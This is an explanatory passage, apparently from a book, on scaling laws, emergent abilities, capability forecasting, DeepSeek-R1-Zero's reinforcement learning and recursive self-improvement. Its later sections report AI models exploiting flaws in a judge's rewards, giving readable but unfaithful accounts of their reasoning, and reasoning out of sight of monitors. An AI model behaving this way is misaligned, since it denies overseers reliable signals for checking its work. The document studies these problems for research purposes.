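|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.00 | 3.59 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

A developer who had measured only the first three losses could fit the formula to them and forecast the fourth, for a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest test. The developer would not need to know what the network learns.

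### A smooth curve from separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for loss to fall smoothly even though a network acquires its skills one at a time. They call these units of skill or knowledge quanta, and make three assumptions about them:

- A network has either learned a skill or not, with nothing in between.
- Networks learn the most useful skills first.
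- The frequencies with which predictions need the skills follow a power law.

The simplest version also assumes that each token requires exactly one skill. A randomly chosen token needs the k-th most common skill with probability

p(k) = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

where a is a positive constant and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Let the loss be h on tokens whose skill the network lacks, and a lower value, l, on the others. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, its average loss is

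L(n) = l + (h − l) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill is still missing. For large n, it is close to the area under the curve x^(−(a+1))/Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−a)/(aZ). The remaining loss is therefore

L(n) − l ≈ (h − l)/(aZ) × n^(−a)

which is a power law in the number of skills.

If a = 1, Z is π²/6, or about 1.645, and the k-th skill has a frequency of 0.608/k². The approximation quickly becomes accurate:

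| Skills learned (n) | Tokens whose skill is missing | Approximation, 0.608/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 5.79% | 6.08% |
| 20 | 2.96% | 3.04% |
| 100 | 0.605% | 0.608% |

Going from 10 skills to 20 roughly halves the remaining loss. The eleventh skill applies to only 0.5 percent of tokens. When the network learns it, the loss on those tokens drops at once from h to l, but the average loss over all tokens falls by 0.5 percent of that difference, which would be almost invisible on a graph.

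To turn this into a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights, so a network with twice as many weights learns twice as many skills. For training data, they assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples of each skill. Rarer skills need more text to supply that minimum, so the number of skills learned grows only as D^(1/(a+1)), where D is the amount of training data. With a = 1, halving the remaining loss takes twice as many weights but four times as much text.

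Real language models improve far more slowly. The team measured an exponent of 0.083 for the number of weights in the Pythia family of open models. If a = 0.083, halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

### How discrete are the skills?

Michaud's team first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones, and extra digits indicate which puzzle to solve. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law. Networks with more neurons or data solved more puzzles, roughly from the most to the least frequent. They learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell as a power law. The mechanism can therefore work, at least on data designed for it.

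The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any smooth curve could be a sum of many small steps. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to chance.

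The team then looked for skills in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, on the theory that training on predictions made by the same part of a network should adjust the same weights. Many groups made sense to a human reader, such as one in which the model was continuing a numerical sequence.

If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.083. The measured exponent was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two values agree within that margin, but the margin is too wide for this to be much of a test. Halving the remaining loss would take 4,200 times as many skills if the exponent were −1.083, but only 18 times as many if it were −1.24.

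Later work has also questioned some of the model's assumptions. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss scales with the number of weights but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti's team found in small networks are better evidence of abrupt gains, but they don't show that networks learn everything in discrete pieces.

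The quantization model suggests why some abilities seem to appear suddenly and others do not. Performance should jump on a task that depends on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, and improve gradually on a task whose skills have very different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues add that developers could forecast an ability if they could estimate how often it would help to predict the training text. But developers would have to identify the skill first, and those planning Llama 3 8B would not have thought to count how often text calls for a rule about subtractions with answers between 150 and 180.

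### Sudden abilities or sudden scores?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Task | Model that first succeeded | Training compute (FLOPs) |
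|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion weights | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion weights | 2.5 × 10^24 |

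Results on Word in Context had already misled experts. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which was much larger, later succeeded without that change.

The main objection came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

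| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy per token rises by only 0.09, but the share of exact matches rises from 0.35 to 0.90. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.001 would get every answer wrong on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and would appear to lack the ability. The formula is only approximate because, as the three researchers acknowledge, the errors in a real answer are not independent.

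The researchers tested the argument on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored by exact matching, accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump suddenly as the models grew. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above zero on exact matches. They also examined published claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and a multiple-choice rule that gives no partial credit.

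Wei's team had already noted that exact matching can hide gradual progress. On six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers had been falling in models that still scored near chance. But the team could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, and some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two exam benchmarks, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Performance improved only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition with different random seeds and tested on longer numbers than those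 in training. Their results formed two clusters, again under a continuous measure. Chance in training can therefore help determine whether a model acquires an ability, so a curve through one model of each size will sometimes jump because of chance.

A smoother measure may also miss what users care about. If a model answers 2,795 to a sum whose answer is 9,795, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the all-or-nothing score is often the important one, and that it is unclear whether developers can predict it from the smoother one. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), the scores of 19 models on a set of reasoning problems stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs and then rose quickly. The paper attributes this pattern to errors that accumulate over several steps,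 because the last step of some problems was a simple division. Even if each step improved gradually, users would still have seen models suddenly become able to solve the problems.

The scoring rule therefore accounts for many of the published jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all of them. Networks can also change abruptly inside, as the formation of induction heads showed. Even where the scoring rule explains a jump, the jump can be hard to forecast. If a developer predicts an accuracy of 0.99 per token and the true figure is 0.97, the developer will expect the model to get 37 percent of 100-token answers exactly right, but it will get only 5 percent.

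### Why individual scores resist forecasting

Scores on multiple-choice tests are no easier to forecast, even though the answers are short. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the available answers. Suppose there are four options and the correct one, A, has a probability of 0.4:

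| | A (correct) | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To distinguish these models, a developer would have to predict both the probability of the correct answer and how the rest of the probability is spread over the wrong answers. As models grow, they often give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, perhaps because they learn which answers are plausible. These probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude.

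The team measured how much each step in calculating the score reduces predictability. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the available answers, the share of questions with such a correlation fell to about 40 percent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because a shift from one wrong answer to another can change the score on one question, and changes on other questions need not offset it.

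The Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities instead of just its top choice, did not restore the lost information either, even though it was one of the measures that made emergent jumps disappear in the 2023 paper. A curve that is smooth in hindsight can therefore still be hard to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy or had no clear trend.

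The results also depended on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The 39 percent figure shows that developers have to check each task separately, though it comes from one set of models and isn't a general success rate.

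### Newer forecasting methods

One response is to skip the loss and fit the score directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights at Apple and used the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. It resembles the formula OpenAI used for HumanEval. Each time compute grows by a certain factor, −log Q halves, which means that accuracy rises to its own square root. Starting from 1 percent, it would go to 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 percent. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, although the same rule applies throughout. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula only to models at least 5 percentage points above chance,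 so like OpenAI's method it needs small models that already have some of the ability.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round this requirement. They give a small model part of a worked solution, so that it scores above zero on problems it could not otherwise solve. They vary the amount of help and fit one S-shaped curve to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

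Here C is the logarithm of a model's compute or size, H is the amount of help, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constants F, L and A set the lowest and highest scores. If β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 4, showing the model half the solution has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, since 4 × 0.5 = 2 × 1. Tests on small models establish this equivalence, and setting H to zero then gives a forecast of a large model's score without help.

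In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of a formula to forecast the scores of language models. They trained it on records of 144 training runs. Its inputs are a model's past scores and the probabilities that model assigns to 256,000 individual words, which retain details that an average loss hides. It also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, and its 80 percent intervals contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time. But the forecaster, which has 19.5 million weights, is hard to interpret too.

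The errors below are in percentage points:

| Method | What it forecasts | Error | Error of a simpler or older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, for models with up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 (mean) | 2.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks, for the rest of a training run after its first fifth | 2.0 (mean) | 3.6 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | 3 hard benchmarks, for the largest model in a family | 4.3 (median) | 21 |

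The last method has the largest error, but its task is also the hardest. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues used models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute to forecast its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. In another case, with data from just two small models, a standard law predicted nearly 100 percent on competition maths. The true score was 12 percent, and the hinted forecast was only 3 points off.

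The GSM8K result depended on favourable conditions. The help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced the smaller model's choice of each token. The researchers also averaged over several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the mean error of their forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Only one of the five model families they studied was designed for scaling experiments.

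All three methods need a benchmark that tests the ability, and hints also need worked solutions. Developers therefore can't use them to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes another predictor, which was trained on records of past experiments and explained more than 95 percent of the variation in held-out BIG-Bench results. Emergent abilities were harder to predict, though not impossible. But ordinary held-out results come from the same pool of models and tasks as the training data, so they are easier to predict than the results of a new generation of models.

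### Forecasting from inside the network

The methods above use only a model's outputs. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an internal measurement to predict when a small transformer would learn to copy repeated sequences. This ability depends on two attention heads: one that attends to the previous token, and an induction head. The previous-token head forms first, so Howe used its formation as an early warning.

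In 30 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning typically came 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of the run, and predicted almost perfectly which networks would learn sooner. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs. The ability appeared within the rule's 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

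Two further experiments showed the limits of the rule. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for another reason, and blocked the copying ability in ten runs. The warning still appeared in all ten. Requiring both the attention head and early signs of copying in the network's outputs eliminated these false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, since the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came.

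This is unusually direct evidence that understanding a mechanism can help to predict an ability. It goes further than the work on modular addition, where researchers measured hidden progress only after the fact. But these networks had only two layers, the forecast was of timing rather than a test score, and Howe already knew which circuit to look for. Developers don't know which circuits produce most of the abilities they would like to forecast.

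Even an accurate forecast of a finished model's performance applies only to a particular way of using the model. Wei's team found that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering maths problems helped only models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOPs, so tests on smaller models would have made the technique look useless. Google DeepMind's paper warns that people outside a company may discover such a technique after a model's release, suddenly giving users access to abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

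## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning that appeared under reinforcement learning

Users of early language models got step-by-step reasoning by asking for it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to write thousands of tokens of reasoning during reinforcement learning, although nobody gave it worked solutions to imitate at that stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, reports that the developers rewarded only correct answers and a required format.

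DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that had received only pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on human-written answers before reinforcement learning. The team skipped this step because they suspected that human examples would limit the methods the model could discover.

### Sixteen attempts at each question

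Each prompt contained a question and an instruction to write the reasoning inside one pair of tags and then the answer inside another. At every training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program then scored each response on whether it used the tags properly and whether its final answer was correct, which the program checked against a known solution or by running code on test cases. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. The team decided against using a second neural network as a judge because long training tends to produce responses that exploit a judge's flaws.

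The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside the format reward. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct responses more probable, including the reasoning, and every token of the wrong ones less probable. The advantages depend on how many responses succeed:

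| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success therefore has a strong effect, but a question the model never answers correctly has none. Two other parts of the formula limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from a recent copy of itself. The whole run took 10,400 steps and about 101,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000.

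### Longer responses and an "aha moment"

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

The responses also grew longer, and the model more often went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Guo's team counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

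A longer response limit may have caused part of this change. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy at that point to the new limit. The use of "wait" surged at about the same time, when the model had more room to reconsider its reasoning.

In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached an awkward fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that the right incentives can produce advanced problem-solving without explicit teaching. The published excerpt is less striking as mathematics, because the first lines after the restart repeat the earlier algebra.

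The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. Its pretraining text was mostly in these two languages, and the reward did not favour either. For DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, the developers first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and hardly affected maths scores, but slightly lowered coding scores.

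"Without teaching" also needs a qualification. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of written-out reasoning and web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### What pass@k measures

If training mainly selects among solutions, a base model should be able to find the same solutions given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

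1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented example with two problems, a base model solves the first 10 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. Its average results are:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME problems, a base model could solve almost all of those that its trained version could. In one training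 run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 64 percent of the problems given 1,024 attempts at each. To check for this, Yue's team read the responses to the hardest problems. They could clearly judge six AIME problems that a base model rarely solved, and five of these had at least one response with valid reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because code has to pass a set of tests.

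The team concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable without giving them fundamentally new ways to reason. They contrasted it with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given.

Their evidence does not cover R1-Zero itself. The main experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and the team left open whether much longer training would change the result. They also thought agents acting over many steps might discover more.

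### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. Given 500 maths questions, the base model already wrote "Aha!", broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking", and proposed to check its work. R1-Zero reflected in this way more often, but reflection did not reliably help. For questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, the team compared 100 responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

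They also questioned what the growing length of the responses meant. GRPO normally divides each response's effect by its number of tokens. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 pushes down each of its tokens by 0.00058 units if it has 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth as much if it has 10,000. Training therefore penalises long wrong responses less than short ones. Removing this bias when training a small model made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

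The bias cannot explain all of the growth, because among correct responses it favours short ones. R1-Zero's correct responses to the maths questions averaged 4,965 characters, eight times as long as the base model's, though some of the extra length comes from harder questions that the base model got wrong.

Some apparent gains also come from starting with an unsuitable prompt. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9 percent on five maths benchmarks with DeepSeek's prompt, but 33.1 percent when given the questions alone. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40 percent in both cases. About 25 points of the 32-point gain with DeepSeek's prompt therefore came from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

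*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also notes that in one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training, a model learned to correct itself in complex ways without ever announcing a discovery. Counting words like "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure whether training has changed how a model reasons.

### What changes inside the model

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged, and in the other models 68.5 to 96 percent were. Fine-tuning on written examples left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

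In two further experiments, the team repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first training and did at least as well on tests, so the other weights contributed little to the improvement. The researchers suspect that few weights change because the model learns from text similar to what it already produces.

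The result is still hard to interpret. The remaining 14 percent of R1-Zero's weights amount to about 94 billion numbers. In the models the team examined layer by layer, the changes were spread almost evenly through the network, so there was no separate reasoning module to inspect.

The difference can look small in the text as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion weights and its trained version. They let the base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, but wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 percent of positions:

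| Who chose the tokens | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, after the opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the gain. The later substitutions mattered more, and inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not match their effect. A few word choices can redirect everything that follows, and the base model's responses became almost as long as the trained model's. But the researchers needed the trained model to find the right places and words. They had located most of the improvement but had not explained how the network makes those choices.

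In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues looked for the change in a model's features. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activity from a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 12 later copies saved during reinforcement learning. Because all the copies shared one dictionary of features, the team could follow each feature over time.

Most of the change was in about ten features in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mainly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps, while some that weakened responded to the things and units mentioned in a problem. When the researchers amplified the stronger features in the original model, it behaved much like the trained one:

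| Model | Correct answer in any format | Correct answer in the required format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original, features amplified | 33.3% | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say this recovers around 80 percent of the gain from training. But most of that gain is in how answers are presented. In one case, the original model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left off the tags, so the scoring program marked it wrong. The differences in the first column are within the margin of error.

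The team also found a set of features that do affect arithmetic. Switching these off in the trained model lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, but forcing them on in the original model reproduced only a small part of the improvement from training. These features stay active while the trained model writes a solution, but fade in the original. Du and colleagues do not know how training sustains them. They identified the changes in formatting much more completely than the changes in reasoning, and R1-Zero has more than 400 times as many weights as the model they studied.

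### The case for new abilities

When Du's team trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 40.8 percent, a gain that better formatting cannot explain. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues had reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues are more cautious about their own result. They took 29 problems that a related model had got wrong before training and right afterward, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

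*KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to gather information over many steps solved more problems in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. It also solved some problems that the base model failed all sixteen times. This is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the base model lacked an ability. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will fail sixteen straight attempts about 72 percent of the time. In Yue's experiments, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models.

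It may also matter when reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a model saved partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on school maths. When the same model was first fine-tuned on written solutions, reinforcement learning still improved pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Yue's maths experiments also used models without such fine-tuning.

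Changing the reward can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced the desired output, a film quotation, only about 0.5 percent of the time. Rewarding only complete success taught it nothing useful. When the researchers also rewarded partial progress, its success rate rose to nearly 50 percent.

### When a rare success becomes a new skill

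Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that we must ask what the base model can do before we can say whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Qu trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models could carry out every skill separately but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning failed to teach them the combination. Reinforcement learning worked well once these models had been trained on a modest number of complete examples.

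The GRPO formula makes this result unsurprising. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98 percent of the groups of 16 responses contain no success, and all their advantages are zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses the same idea to predict when a model will learn a new action. In its experiments, the model learned the action after it had succeeded in a certain number of groups. The researchers could calculate this number before training, and it held for different model sizes and versions of GRPO. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any training method may in the worst case need an exponential number of attempts to improve much on the base model.

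But making existing steps more reliable can produce abilities that look new, for the same reason that exact-match scores can jump while accuracy per token improves smoothly. Suppose a base model can perform every step of a 100-step solution, but gets each one right only half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in 10^30 attempts, too rarely to find by sampling, so in practice it cannot solve the problem. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 99 percent, the model will complete the solution more than a third of the time.

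On this view, Yue and colleagues may be right about where the skills come from and still understate what reinforcement learning can do with them. Pass@k can show that a base model has an ability, but a model that fails a problem in a few hundred attempts may still have the skills needed to solve it.

This also makes some forecasting possible. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher scores after it. A developer could use pass@k to judge which known tasks are worth training on, but not to predict that a model would start mixing languages.

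### Does written reasoning remove the opacity?

R1-Zero's developers can read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This text can run to thousands of tokens for a single problem, and it reveals far more than an attribution graph does about a typical answer. The model can use intermediate results it has written down, so the text is more than a commentary. Someone checking a solution can often find the line where it goes wrong.

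But the chain of thought does not explain how the network produced each line. It shows that R1-Zero wrote "Wait" after the awkward equation instead of continuing, while the computation that led to that word involved billions of weights and does not appear in the text.

The text may also be a poor guide to the steps themselves. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties:

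- Legible reasoning is reasoning that a person can read and follow.
- Reasoning has good coverage if it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer.
- Faithful reasoning reflects the process that actually produced the answer.

The paper offers ways to measure the first two, but not the third. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which made it harder to read, and the developers could see that at once. Unfaithful reasoning is harder to notice because it can be easy to read. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a clear but false account of how it had added two numbers.

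A correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning before it is valid either. The researchers examined 25 of the hardest school maths problems that one of Yue's trained models solved, and found valid reasoning for 23. For the other two, every response with the right answer used faulty reasoning. The model may have guessed, or it may have computed something it did not write down, and researchers cannot tell which from the text alone.

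Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee any reasoning. In one of Du's training runs, the average response to the training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9. The model had learned to give only an answer in the required tags, and its reward stayed high. On new questions, it still wrote solutions of normal length. R1-Zero's responses grew under a similar kind of reward, presumably because writing more helped the model solve problems it could not solve otherwise.

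*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that legible reasoning may depend on how developers currently train their models. As developers use more reinforcement learning, the text may drift from ordinary human writing. If they reward reasoning for looking good, it may become less faithful. Even a reward for final answers alone can influence the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

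The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has followed this problem during 2026. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts to identify ways oversight could get worse. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Developers then have no written reasoning to check, and the explanation has to come from the network's internal activity.

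Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability is closely tied to pretraining (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). Better pretraining also gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to build on. If the link holds, leaving the content of the reasoning out of the reward, as DeepSeek did, would not be enough to keep future models' reasoning visible.

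## Can a system that nobody can read improve itself?

DeepSeek's developers made R1-Zero far better at mathematics without knowing what most of the changes to its weights do. Early writers on machine intelligence expected AI systems to improve differently, by understanding their own design and rewriting it. If neural networks are too opaque for that, their opacity may also limit how fast AI can improve itself.

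### The seed AI and the argument from opacity

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the idea a more specific form, the seed AI, a program built to understand and modify itself. It would read its own source code and fix flaws that its programmers had missed. Each improved version would be better at finding further flaws. Yudkowsky thought the whole process might take weeks or hours.

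A seed AI needs code that it can read. Once deep learning had become the dominant method, some participants in online debates about AI concluded that a trained network would make a poor seed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To redesign its own mind, a system must be able to tell how a change to its parts would affect its abilities.
2. The people who make large trained networks cannot tell this.
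3. The network is probably no clearer to itself, because access to its own weights gives it only what its developers already have.
4. It therefore cannot redesign itself as a seed AI would, and has to improve through training, which is slow and expensive.

Some evidence supports the third step. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add, but its account of how it adds is wrong, so having an ability does not give a model knowledge of the mechanism behind it. However, a model could also study its own weights from the outside, as a researcher does. If AI became better at interpretability than people are, the third step would fail.

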